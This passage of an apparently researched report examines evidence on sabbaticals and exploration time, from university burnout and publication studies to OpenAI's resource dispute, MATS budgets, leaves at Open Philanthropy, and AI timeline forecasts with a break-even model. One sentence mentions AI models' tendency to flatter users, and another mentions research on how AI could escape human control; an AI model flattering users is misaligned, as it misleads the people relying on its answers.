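| Positive feelings | 3.38 | 3.63 | 3.30 | 3.24 | 3.25 | 3.27 |
| Life satisfaction | 3.66 | 3.85 | 3.62 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 3.35 |

The size of these changes can be judged against the standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. Stress fell by about 1.4 standard deviations during the leave and burnout by 0.8, which are large effects. Positive feelings rose by only about a third of a standard deviation and life satisfaction by about a quarter.

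Most of the gain had disappeared by the middle of the first semester back. Only stress was still significantly lower than before the leave, and only about a fifth of its original drop remained. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that the leave prevented a decline in life satisfaction, because the comparison group's score fell while the leave group's ended about where it began. The evidence for this is weak, since the difference between the two groups' changes from the first questionnaire to the last was not statistically significant.

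The comparison group makes the main result fairly convincing. Its stress and burnout scores hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from a good year for all academics. The two groups also started at nearly the same level, which makes it unlikely that the people on leave were unusually exhausted and would have recovered anyway. But the researchers had invited 819 people who were going on leave, so the 129 who took part may not be typical, and everyone knew the study was about sabbaticals. Some of the stress questions are also about lack of time, and a year without teaching would improve those answers almost automatically.

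Davidson and colleagues examined who gained most among all 248 people who had answered the questionnaire during their leave. Detachment from the ordinary job made the most consistent difference. Detached people had little contact with their workplace, seldom thought about it, and spent the leave on activities unlike their usual ones. Their burnout score fell by 1.38, compared with 0.87 for the others, and only the detached group was still significantly less stressed or burnt out after returning. Burnout also fell more among people who felt in control of their time and whom they spent it with, by 1.46 compared with 0.81.

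Going abroad helped in a narrower way. The researchers asked people how much they had recently gained or lost of 12 resources, including energy, free time and professional knowledge. Those who went abroad reported larger gains during the leave than those who stayed in their own country, but after returning they reported greater losses than they had before leaving. Changes in stress, burnout, positive feelings and life satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups.

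All these comparisons among people on leave are weaker evidence than the comparison with matched colleagues, because the same questionnaire measured control, detachment and well-being during the leave. People who were happy for some other reason may have described their leave more favourably.

Davidson and colleagues advise employers not to disturb people on sabbatical. This advice is sensible for recovery but conflicts with what many universities want from the leave. A professor who spends it finishing a planned book is doing a familiar part of the job, and Harvard expects professors on leave to keep advising their students.

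The study did not measure research output. Goltz and Sotirin credit it with finding better performance after the leave, but Davidson and colleagues only predicted this, partly because academics believe leave improves their work. For an employer worried about exhaustion, how quickly the effect fades matters more than its size. A leave every seventh year gives considerable relief while it lasts, but the professor returns to the same workload.

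### Publications before and after leave

In a University of Alabama study summarized by Goltz and Sotirin, professors reported that sabbaticals benefited their teaching and scholarship, but objective measures did not support this. *Come from away* (Pillinger, Lemon and colleagues, 2019) cites a more favourable review, which linked 52 physician sabbaticals at one institution to 89 peer-reviewed publications. That is fewer than two per sabbatical, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the physicians would have published if they had stayed at work.

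Ioppolo and Wooding had far more data. They collected the dates of all 2,362 sabbaticals that Cambridge academics took from 2010 to 2019, along with 61,113 publications by the same 1,319 people. The burst of publications they at first seemed to find soon after leave came mostly from the way they had counted.

Total publications can look higher soon after a sabbatical than in later years because many academics take another sabbatical within a few years, which restarts the count of years. Suppose 100 professors each publish two papers every year, and 60 of them go on leave again after two years. The group publishes 200 papers in the first year after the sabbatical but only 80 in the third, because just 40 professors reach a third year. When Ioppolo and Wooding divided the number of publications by the number of academics in each year after a sabbatical, they no longer saw an increase.

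The database gave a January date to every publication whose month was unknown. Because most Cambridge sabbaticals start in October, this created a false peak in the monthly figures four months into the leave. With those records removed, working papers still seemed to become more frequent in the months after a sabbatical began. New ideas might appear first in working papers, which are drafts that researchers circulate before formal publication. Researchers may also have published slightly more books and chapters, but Ioppolo and Wooding suspect that these were older projects that people finally had time to finish.

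The flat line for journal articles is weak evidence that sabbaticals have no effect. An article can appear years after the idea behind it, so academics who take regular leave are always publishing work that an earlier leave made possible. If every sabbatical raised output by a similar amount over the following five or six years, the line would still look roughly flat. Counting articles also gives a paper that opens a new field the same weight as a routine one. The study had no comparison group of academics who took no leave.

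The 24 academics whom Ioppolo and Wooding interviewed valued uninterrupted time above everything else, because teaching and administration broke their ordinary days into slots of an hour or two. A historian of science said that nobody in the humanities could start a new project without a sabbatical, because reading around an unfamiliar field takes so long. The historian had spent 18 months on leave and a fellowship preparing a project on the Board of Longitude, with no track record in the area, and then won a five-year grant for it. Another interviewee used a sabbatical to move from observing people in the field to running laboratory experiments.

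These are real cases of exploration, and a committee that demanded evidence of preparation might have turned the historian down. But six of the interviewees had won research prizes, and the researchers chose the other 18 from academics whose publications scored highly on measures such as citations, so a scholar who spent a sabbatical reading around a field and found nothing was much less likely to be interviewed. One academic who had not yet had a sabbatical planned to spend it writing up old conference papers, which is useful but not exploration.

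The interviews also show that sabbaticals free Cambridge academics from lectures and committees. One academic said that research during term had become impossible. An organization whose staff do research all day would probably gain less from a leave of the same length, because they already have some of the unbroken time that the Cambridge academics lack.

### Is time really what is missing?

Released time, such as a term with one fewer course to teach, is a cheaper way to deal with a crowded week. It can help only if people aren't doing research because they lack time. In *Librarians and Faculty Members*, Boice, Scepanski and Wilson compared matched groups of librarians and professors who had come under new pressure to publish, and found reasons to doubt that lack of time was the obstacle.

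Both groups said they were too busy to write. Boice and colleagues checked how the participants spent their weeks and concluded that they had enough time for scholarship. The librarians worked longer weeks on campus, but the two groups coped in similar ways, and neither used the available time even after being told how to. Boice and colleagues put more weight on insecurity about writing, entrenched habits and unsupportive workplaces than on lack of time. If they are right, a professor who is released from a course will probably spend the extra hours on the same activities as before.

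The participants were working under their ordinary loads, so this was not a direct test of released time. It also seems to contradict the Cambridge academics, who said they couldn't think in scattered hours. The two accounts may be about different kinds of work. Someone with finished results can write them up in short sessions, if they can get into the habit. Learning a new field that way is much harder. Released time might therefore suit people with a backlog of papers, while those who want to find a new question need a continuous block of time.

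No study described here gives a good causal estimate of how much a sabbatical or a released course adds to research output. Professors who go on leave have usually applied for it, and both they and their universities have some say in the timing. Limits on the number of sabbaticals could allow a better test. Goltz and Sotirin mention one university that limited sabbaticals to 5% of its faculty, however good the other proposals were, and another that typically approved only half of them. If such a university ranks its applicants, a researcher could compare the later output of those just above and just below the cutoff. None of the studies described by Goltz and Sotirin or by Ioppolo and Wooding made this comparison.

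### Long leaves in other occupations

Outside universities, people on sabbatical often do no research. Kira Schabram, a management researcher at the University of Washington, and her colleagues Bloom and DiDonna studied 50 professionals in various fields who had taken long leaves. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's "A Sabbatical Isn't a Fun Vacation" (2023) describes the three patterns they found. People on a "working holiday" rested and worked on a passion project, such as a novel, then usually returned to the same job. Those on a "free dive" combined rest with exploration, such as a long-distance hike. They tended to stay in their profession, but some asked for a promotion or changed employer. People on "quests" rested, explored and practiced new skills, and their lives changed the most.

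Exploration here means working out what one wants from life, so the study offers little evidence on whether leave produces research ideas. It is more relevant to retention. Employers worry that people will use a sabbatical to find another job, and some people do. In HRD's *Give your employees a sabbatical. The ROI will surprise you*, Schabram replies that those who don't come back were already burnt out and would have quit anyway.

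Interviews with people who took leave can't establish that, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. DiDonna's own story suggests the opposite. He took four months away from what had been his dream job, at the financial technology company he had founded, and decided to change careers. He says the sabbatical gave him the confidence and energy to do so.

Both researchers also have a stake in the subject. DiDonna founded The Sabbatical Project, which campaigns for employers to offer sabbaticals, and has written a book on their benefits. Schabram is the project's head of research. Their findings may still be right, but their involvement is a reason to seek evidence from people with no stake in the result. HRD reports, without giving figures, that turnover is lower at companies that introduced sabbaticals. Its example is Intel, which has offered them for over four decades, and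 its source is the executive in charge of Intel's benefits.

The advice on how long a sabbatical should last is no better tested. Schabram thinks the deeper benefits begin at about six months. The Durfee Foundation, which has funded sabbaticals for leaders of Los Angeles nonprofits since 1997, recommends three. By one estimate, people need six to eight weeks to stop thinking about work, so a three-month sabbatical would give them only five to seven weeks after that. The foundation chose three months partly to spare the staff who cover for the absent leader. In a small organization, that may matter more than the ideal length for the person on leave.

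### The people who stay behind

Staff who take over the work of a person on leave can benefit from it. In a survey of 69 leaders who had taken Durfee sabbaticals, more than 40% said they had gained confidence in their staff. The foundation asks leaders to spend six months to a year preparing, which includes deciding who will take over each duty and when, if ever, anyone may interrupt the leave. A consultant who helped design a similar programme in Pittsburgh said that its first group of leaders did not take back everything they had delegated.

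Elizabeth Atwell, a project manager at a sustainable-agriculture nonprofit, described working there while the boss was away for three months. Atwell and other colleagues dealt with new partners and funders and solved problems without asking for direction. Fields, who founded the nonprofit Accountability Counsel, took three months of paid leave after leading it for twelve years. During her absence, the staff finished a new pay framework and introduced every other Friday off, and the organization kept both changes. Fields writes that morale rose and productivity was the same or better, but gives no numbers.

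These accounts come from people who chose to take or fund sabbaticals and were pleased with the outcome. The survey measured how leaders felt about their staff, not whether the organization did better, and well over half of the leaders may have noticed no change. An article of advice would be less likely to include an unhappy deputy. Accountability Counsel pays bonuses when someone has to take on substantial extra duties, acknowledging that covering for a colleague is a burden as well as an opportunity.

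University students can't take over a professor's job in the same way. Goltz and Sotirin cite a study of teaching evaluations for 15 social scientists, in which the only significant change after a sabbatical was a fall in student satisfaction. The evidence of harm to doctoral students is stronger. Two economists gathered data on nearly all the advisers and doctoral students in the top 50 American economics departments from 1998 to 2015 and studied what happened when a female professor went on leave.

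Women who were in the third year of their doctorate at the time, when many economics students are choosing a topic and an adviser, published less in the five years after they graduated, by an amount equal to a third of the average for all students in the sample. Their chance of getting an academic job dropped by 9.8 percentage points, from an average of about 49%. Men in the same position published more and were more likely to stay in academia, so the overall effect on departments was smaller than the effect on these women.

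The students did not choose when the professor left, which makes this evidence more persuasive than a simple comparison of students with and without a mentor. A general decline in the department would presumably have hurt the men too. The economists think women lost guidance and contacts they were more likely to get from a female professor, while men benefited from weaker competition.

The effect was probably so large because the female students had so few female professors to turn to. One woman's leave reduced the number present by an average of 40%. The same leave might do little harm in a department with plenty of suitable advisers. Junior members of a research group with only two or three experienced supervisors are in a position more like that of the female students, so the group should find them another regular adviser before a supervisor goes on leave.

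## Reports from AI companies, safety organizations and their funders

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of exploration time at an AI company or AI safety organization. The evidence comes from press reports, interviews, announcements by people going on leave and the terms of training programmes. It can't show how much exploration time adds to research, for much the same reasons that 3M's list of products can't. But it comes from places where many people expect very capable AI soon, and it shows that many ideas about AI are expensive to test, a problem that free hours don't solve.

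### The dispute over exploratory research at OpenAI

Jerry Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and later led work on its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. He announced on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). In a message to colleagues, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI."

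Tworek was interested in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. According to *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, people close to Tworek said he had asked for more computing power and staff, and that OpenAI's leaders had refused. This led to a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, who reportedly disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing design for large language models was more promising.

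Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to language models. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people said that anyone working on something other than language models often got none, or too little to find out whether an idea worked. A former senior employee said the company was willing in theory to do other research but made it so hard to get resources for it that people felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

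The report connects two other departures to the same shift, but they have less to do with exploration. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Two people familiar with Andrea Vallone's exit described her work, protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT, as an "impossible" mission.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the staff's description. He said long-term foundational research still took up most of the company's computing power and investment, and included "hundreds of bottom-up projects". He had described the system in more detail two months earlier, in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). OpenAI then had about 500 researchers and 300 projects. Every one to two months, Chen and Pachocki reviewed and ranked all the projects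 in a spreadsheet to help decide who got computing power. Chen said more of it went to exploration than to training the finished models.

Both accounts could be accurate. Chen meant exploration in March's sense, which includes speculative work that managers choose. A team that spends a year looking for a better way to train language models is exploring, even if Chen and Pachocki picked the direction. Tworek wanted to pick a direction that Pachocki did not believe in, and to have the means to pursue it. OpenAI could spend most of its computing on exploration and still give very little to an idea like that. The frequent rankings would also make it hard for a slow project to survive, since one that needed a year to show results would be ranked at least six times.

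Neither side's evidence is very strong. Researchers who lost the argument over resources had more reason to talk to a reporter than those who got what they asked for, and Chen was defending his own decisions without giving figures. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many computing requests it granted and how much computing it gave to projects outside the main programme. The company later cut Sora, its video generator, a decision its leaders discussed in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. That fits the staff's report that the Sora team felt neglected, but a decision about one product is weak evidence about the rest of the research.

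By June 2026, Chen was describing a more concentrated programme. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), he said each research group should contribute about three to five bets to the company's plan. Managers received large amounts of computing for these bets, plus flexible pools that they could use for anything they believed in. The manager still decides how to use the pool, but a researcher has to persuade only that one person, as Art Fry did at 3M, instead of competing with 300 projects for the attention of two executives.

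OpenAI's reasoning models began as an unpopular idea. Chen recalled people asking why the company should try something else "when you have a machine that works", which resembles March's account of how organizations get stuck with familiar methods. Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, believed in the idea enough to push the work forward, but persuading the rest of the company still took a lot of effort. This is a good example of exploration paying off, though it depended on senior sponsors. Chen also said that individual researchers came up with some core parts of the research plan without being steered towards them, but he did not say which parts, which makes this weaker evidence for exploration time.

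In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek also describes the major AI companies as making nearly identical products by improving the same technology. He blames competition, rigid divisions between teams, and salaries so high that researchers prefer quick successes to risky projects that could get them fired. If he is right about salaries, a free day each week would not help much, because researchers would spend it on something safe. The volunteers in the lemonade-stand experiment, who had only a few dollars at stake, also searched less successfully when they could lose their place.

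Pachocki disputes that OpenAI neglected Tworek's subject. In a 2026 interview that Chiang transcribed in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, he says continual learning is "the thing that we're building", and that the most progress on it so far has come from larger models trained with existing methods. According to Chiang's summary, OpenAI deliberately reserves a large share of its computing power for the most scalable approaches to general intelligence and accepts that it must give up other things. Pachocki and Tworek therefore seem to have differed over how to reach a goal they shared.

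Tworek has since started a company to develop new learning algorithms and model designs, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. If it succeeds, people will probably cite it as proof that OpenAI should have given him more freedom. To judge the policy fairly, they would also need to know what happened to the other ideas OpenAI turned down.

### Computing as a condition of exploration

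A rule protecting Tworek's hours would not have resolved the dispute, because he was short of computing power and staff. To test a new training method, a researcher has to train one model with it and another in the usual way, then compare them. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so a convincing test requires repeating the comparison at several sizes, and the computing power needed rises steeply with size.

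Suppose the smallest comparison costs $2,000, the next $20,000 and the largest $200,000. A researcher with a $25,000 allowance can finish the first two but won't learn whether the method works at the size that matters. An executive who sees only the small results may reasonably doubt them and refuse the larger test. The researcher has had plenty of free time and used it well, but the idea is no closer to adoption.

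A manager who can't take back a researcher's free day can still refuse a request for computing. At least for this kind of research, exploration time is therefore protected in name only unless some computing comes with it. The older cases also required more than time. Fry needed extra money from his boss, and the Howard Hughes investigators received research budgets along with their freedom.

MATS, a nonprofit, trains AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors for about three months. It pays each fellow a stipend and provides a separate computing budget. It published its terms for summer 2026, then new terms for its autumn cohort and for the next cohort, which starts in January 2027.

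| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Computing budget | Computing for each $1 of stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total | $0.80 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | $1.60 |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month | Up to $2.50 |
| Winter 2027, other | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $8,000 a month | Up to $1.25 |

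Over three cohorts, MATS's computing budget for a technical fellow went from less than the stipend to as much as two and a half times the stipend. At the winter rates, a fellow could use about $44,000 of computing in 12 weeks while receiving a stipend of less than $18,000. These are the amounts MATS is prepared to provide, and they don't measure what the extra computing achieves. An employer that budgets only for salaries when it plans exploration time may be leaving out computing, the larger cost.

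Some exploration needs hardly any computing. A researcher can work on theory or policy, or try to decide what to work on next, with little more than time and people to talk to. Two senior people at a major AI safety funder used their leaves to work on that decision.

### Holden Karnofsky's leave in 2023

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large charitable funder of AI safety research, and ran it jointly with Alexander Berger. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), Karnofsky announced a leave of about three months, possibly longer, starting on 8 March, to explore working directly on AI safety. He would remain an employee at first, while Berger ran the organization alone.

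Karnofsky had several possible projects in mind and began with safety standards, written expectations that AI companies would not build or release systems that testing had shown were too dangerous. He wanted to see whether he could help the people already drafting them. He had a conflict of interest, because his wife was president and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He said he might have to limit himself to advice, or even decide that he couldn't work on standards at all.

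He gave two main reasons for the leave. He thought AI capable of transforming the world might arrive within the decade, although he put the chance at no more than 50%, and that he might be more useful working on the problem directly than making grants. He had also long preferred building organizations to running one indefinitely. When a reader asked whether he was switching from a marathon to a sprint, he said that he did not expect to work longer hours and that AI timelines were only part of the reason.

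Another reader thought Karnofsky could do more for AI safety as head of a major funder. Dustin Moskovitz, who helped make the decision as one of the organization's four leaders, agreed that Karnofsky had a lot of influence on AI safety in that job. But Moskovitz was "somewhat relieved" by the move because very few people knew as much about the subject as Karnofsky, who could now apply that knowledge directly. They disagreed about how much his direct work would be worth, and the leave was a way to find out more before he resigned, without giving up much.

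On 27 July, about four and a half months after the leave began, Karnofsky announced the outcome in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023). Berger would remain CEO, and Karnofsky would stay as director of AI strategy and work only on AI. Karnofsky had expected that he might join or start another organization, but he did not yet want to. Open Philanthropy later announced that he was moving to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, as a visiting scholar. He planned to study which AI abilities could raise the risk of a catastrophe, how to notice them early and what precautions they would require. He described this as a continuation of his work of about the past year.

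The leave seems to have worked as a trial of a new career. Karnofsky tried direct work while he still had a job to return to, then stayed with the subject but gave up the idea of a new organization. He might well have made the same change without the leave. He and his colleagues had been discussing how Open Philanthropy could run without him since 2018, and had prepared for this step for more than a year. Other organizations can therefore learn little from the handover to Berger about what would happen if a leader left for three months at short notice.

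### Ajeya Cotra's leave in 2024

Karnofsky's change of role was a setback for at least one person he managed. Ajeya Cotra, who joined Open Philanthropy's circle in 2016, spent most of her first six or seven years there on long research projects about AI, such as when very capable AI might arrive and how it could escape human control. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she recalled that Karnofsky wanted this work, gave her a lot of time and argued with her about its substance.

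In late 2022, the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose foundation had promised money to hundreds of people, left many AI safety researchers without funding. Open Philanthropy issued an emergency call for proposals, and Cotra, who had never made a grant, made about 50 in six weeks. About a year later, around the time Karnofsky stepped back, she took charge of Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety research. The remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI. They let her run the programme as she wished, but she had wanted them to debate her plans.

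Cotra had a lot of freedom at this point and found it lonely. She tried to build a team, but her idea of the programme was still vague, which made hiring difficult, and she was rarely satisfied with work she delegated. By mid-2024 she was burning out. Her account resembles John Pierce's complaint that he had too much freedom and too little guidance when he started at Bell Labs. Cotra was much more experienced than Pierce had been, so the need for guidance may depend on how new the job is as well as on the person's experience.

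In September 2024 she took four months off. She started a new shared house, took up exercise, which she later gave up, and helped with the first Curve conference, which brings together people who disagree about AI's effects on society. She also thought hard about why the job had gone badly. She did some writing, which she said was good for her, though she had not published most of it by the time of the interview.

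She came back wanting to advise the people at the centre of an organization rather than run a small programme at its edge, and to study questions more deeply than grantmaking usually allows. She also concluded that she had underrated the importance of who her manager was and how often she talked to colleagues. Towards the end of the leave she planned to write independently for a while, but she changed her mind because Open Philanthropy was about to appoint a new director for its work on global catastrophic risks, who would need someone to explain the field.

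Cotra spent most of 2025 helping that director, Emily Oehlsen, and said she was working more than she had just before her leave but found it less hard. She fared better than most professors in the study by Davidson and colleagues, where nearly all the relief disappeared within a semester. But the professors went back to the same jobs, while Cotra returned to a different role under a manager she liked. The new role could explain the whole improvement. The leave may still have helped her choose it, and she was glad she had not resigned instead.

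At the time of the interview, Ajeya Cotra was on a work trial at METR, which measures how close AI systems are to dangerous abilities, and she joined soon afterwards. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* describes her job as assessing the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. That is close to the research she did in her early years at Open Philanthropy. She said in the interview that if she had graduated in 2022, she would probably have applied to MATS and then to a safety research group.

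### Did either leave produce research?

Neither account contains much evidence of new research. Karnofsky investigated safety standards, but his announcements don't show whether he learned anything during those months that he would not have learned in his new job. Cotra describes spending most of her leave on rest, other people's projects and reflection. She published little, but she took the leave to recover, so her output is not a fair test of whether it succeeded.

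Both people changed what they worked on, which may matter more than a few extra papers. If four months away helps someone spend the next five years on a better problem, even a small improvement in each year's work could make up for the time away. But the gain is very hard to measure, because doing so means guessing what the person would have done otherwise. The reports also come from two prominent people who were able to step back and were happy with the results. People who lost momentum during a leave and left the field are unlikely to appear on a podcast.

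Cotra's most productive exploration seems to have happened at work. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, listed several concerns she had raised two and a half years earlier that had since become mainstream, such as models' tendency to flatter users and the value of monitoring models' written reasoning, though he added that she had not originated all of them. She had spent her early years on long, largely self-directed projects with a manager who wanted the answers. This arrangement lasted years instead of months, and it was less like a sabbatical than like the shared decisions that worked best for scientists with doctorates in Pelz and Andrews' survey.

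### Exploration phases in AI safety training

Some AI safety training programmes give newcomers time to try out questions before committing to one. Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team studying the inner workings of AI models, mentors fellows at MATS and calls the first stage an exploration phase. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) describes a plan for about 32 people to take part online for five weeks in February and March 2026, after which about eight of them would go on to 12 weeks of in-person research from June.

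The previous round, in autumn 2025, began with three part-time weeks in which participants could read, attend talks or try projects of a few days each. They then worked full time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. Nanda chose who advanced to the next stage largely on the quality of their sprint projects.

This exploration block is also a contest that three-quarters of the participants lose. People with two weeks to impress a mentor will probably avoid questions that might take two months to produce any result. The stipend reduces the risk somewhat. An undated version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists a $4,800 payment for people who leave after Nanda's first stage. Ederer and Manso found that a consolation payment partly offset the damage from a threat of early termination, and paying people who don't advance may have a similar effect here.

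Participants who don't advance can still benefit from the sprint. After an earlier round, Nanda reported helping eight to ten of them turn their projects into papers, while five found other mentors at MATS. Another mentor, Arthur Conmy, also interviews people whom Nanda can't take (MATS, *Arthur Conmy*). Nanda's median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. But these participants badly wanted to enter the field, and a researcher who already has a good job would be giving up more.

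MATS fellows usually work on an independent project that they define with their mentor in the early weeks, according to *Applying to MATS*, a guide for applicants. In past cohorts they then had to submit a proposal or research plan, and later present a poster. A university asks for a similar plan before it grants a sabbatical, whereas MATS asks for it after fellows have had some paid time to explore, so they can discover that their first idea was poor without having promised to finish it.

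About 75% of fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months, according to MATS. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes this period as a continuation of their independent research with mentoring and support. The programme has published results for an earlier extension, which ran for four months in 2024 with 36 scholars. About five months after it ended, MATS reported that 75% of the scholars had published a paper, a forum post or a body of code. Of these, 57% had work accepted at a conference, or about 43% of all scholars in the extension.

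That is a respectable record for people at the start of their careers. It doesn't show what freedom contributed, because the scholars also had mentors, money and colleagues, and MATS had already selected them twice. No comparison group received the same support with assigned questions. The programme could create one fairly easily by randomly assigning willing fellows either to choose their own project or to take one from their mentor's list.

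### What funders offer

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offers grants to individuals who want to move into work on risks from advanced AI or engineered pandemics, or to build skills for it. It accepts applications at any time and aims to review them within six weeks. In May 2026 it began several weeks of joint evaluation with BlueDot Impact, which runs similar grant programmes. *Career Development and Transition Funding*, a listing of the same programme, describes it as open to people at any career stage and includes testing one's fit for a career among its uses.

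A grant like this could pay for a leave like Karnofsky's, in which a person tries a new kind of work before committing to it. It seems less suited to a safety researcher who wants six months to pursue a strange idea before returning to the same job, since that person isn't changing careers. An organization might instead apply to a broader Coefficient Giving call for programmes and events. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington, lists residencies and visitor programmes among what the call can fund. A safety organization could use a residency to give outside researchers a few months with its staff and equipment, but its own employees would still need someone to release them from assigned work.

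These schemes are probably a small part of the funder's spending. Its technical AI safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The freedom this money gives researchers depends partly on whether the funder backs a person or a particular line of research.

In an interview, Cotra said that from 2015 to 2022 most of Open Philanthropy's decisions on technical safety grants depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. This selection method resembles person-based funding, even when a grant was formally for a project. Cotra disagreed with this approach and wanted the funder to work out why a line of research mattered, how it might succeed and what success would make possible. In late 2023 she put this into practice with a detailed call for tests of AI agents, which are systems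 that carry out tasks on their own. The call described what a good test would look like and urged applicants to make their tasks much harder. It led to $25 million in grants, and a broader companion call led to another $2 million to $3 million.

Cotra thought this preparation led to better grants because she could help researchers find the most useful version of their idea. She conceded that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much research, across ten different areas, with far less effort. Even after months of study, a funder is likely to remain uncertain and spread its money anyway. A narrow call for proposals also offers little to a researcher who thinks the funder has chosen the wrong question, which was roughly Tworek's position at OpenAI.

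## Whether a short AI timeline removes the case for exploration

When Karnofsky went on leave in 2023, he thought AI had at most a 50% chance of transforming the world within the decade. Some forecasters now expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers within about a year. If they are right, a new line of research has very little time to make up for the assigned work it displaces.

### How short the forecasts have become

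Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without it. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

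The same group had been much less certain three months earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's timelines had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason the group had become more certain by November was a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

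Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR's public measurements also show rapid progress. METR gives AI models tasks that skilled people have timed themselves on, and estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this "time horizon" had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 500 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work, in early 2028. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that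 the doubling time hardly depended on the method used to estimate the human times, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would move the early-2028 date by only about four months.

A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, as extrapolated from METR's chart, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap would put real tasks 18 months behind even if they lengthened at METR's rate, and Naam finds that OpenAI's were lengthening much more slowly. METR's newer tests also found weaknesses in AI models' judgment. The models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered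 none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

On the other hand, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. Only AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly.

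An organization therefore has to take 2027 seriously without relying on it. Forecasts can also change substantially during an exploration. In April the AI Futures Project brought forward Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding by more than a year, and the group's November revision was about as large. A researcher who began a three-month exploration in August, thinking more than two years remained, would have finished just as the estimate fell to about one year.

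### When an exploration repays its cost

A simple calculation shows how much time an exploration needs to be worthwhile. Suppose a researcher's assigned work yields 1 unit of value a month. Exploring a new direction takes *c* months of full-time work and yields nothing during that time. With probability *p*, the direction is good and yields *r* units a month from then on. Otherwise, the researcher returns to assigned work. This resembles Manso's choice between an old method and a new one, except that the exploration can last any number of months.

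After the exploration, the expected yield per month, *g*, is

*g* = *pr* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*(*r* − 1).

If *T* months remain before the deadline, exploring first yields *g*(*T* − *c*) in total, while assigned work alone yields *T*. The two are equal when

*T* = *cg* / (*g* − 1).

This is the break-even horizon, the least time that must remain before the deadline for the exploration to repay the assigned work it displaces.

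Suppose a research direction takes three months to investigate and has a 1-in-10 chance of tripling the researcher's output. Then *g* is 1.2 and the break-even horizon is 3 × 1.2 / 0.2, or 18 months. The researcher gives up 3 units of assigned work during the first three months, then gains an expected 0.2 units a month, so it takes another 15 months to make up the loss.

If the researcher explores one day a week, the same three months of work take 15 months. The loss is still 3 units, but the gains don't begin until month 16, so the break-even horizon is 30 months. It would be even longer if the researcher lost time each week working out where they had left off.

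The break-even horizon is shorter when colleagues can also use what the explorer finds. If one person in a team of five explores full time and all five follow a success, the expected gain is 1 unit a month instead of 0.2. The team then takes three months to recover the 3 units lost during the three months of exploration, so it breaks even six months after the exploration begins.

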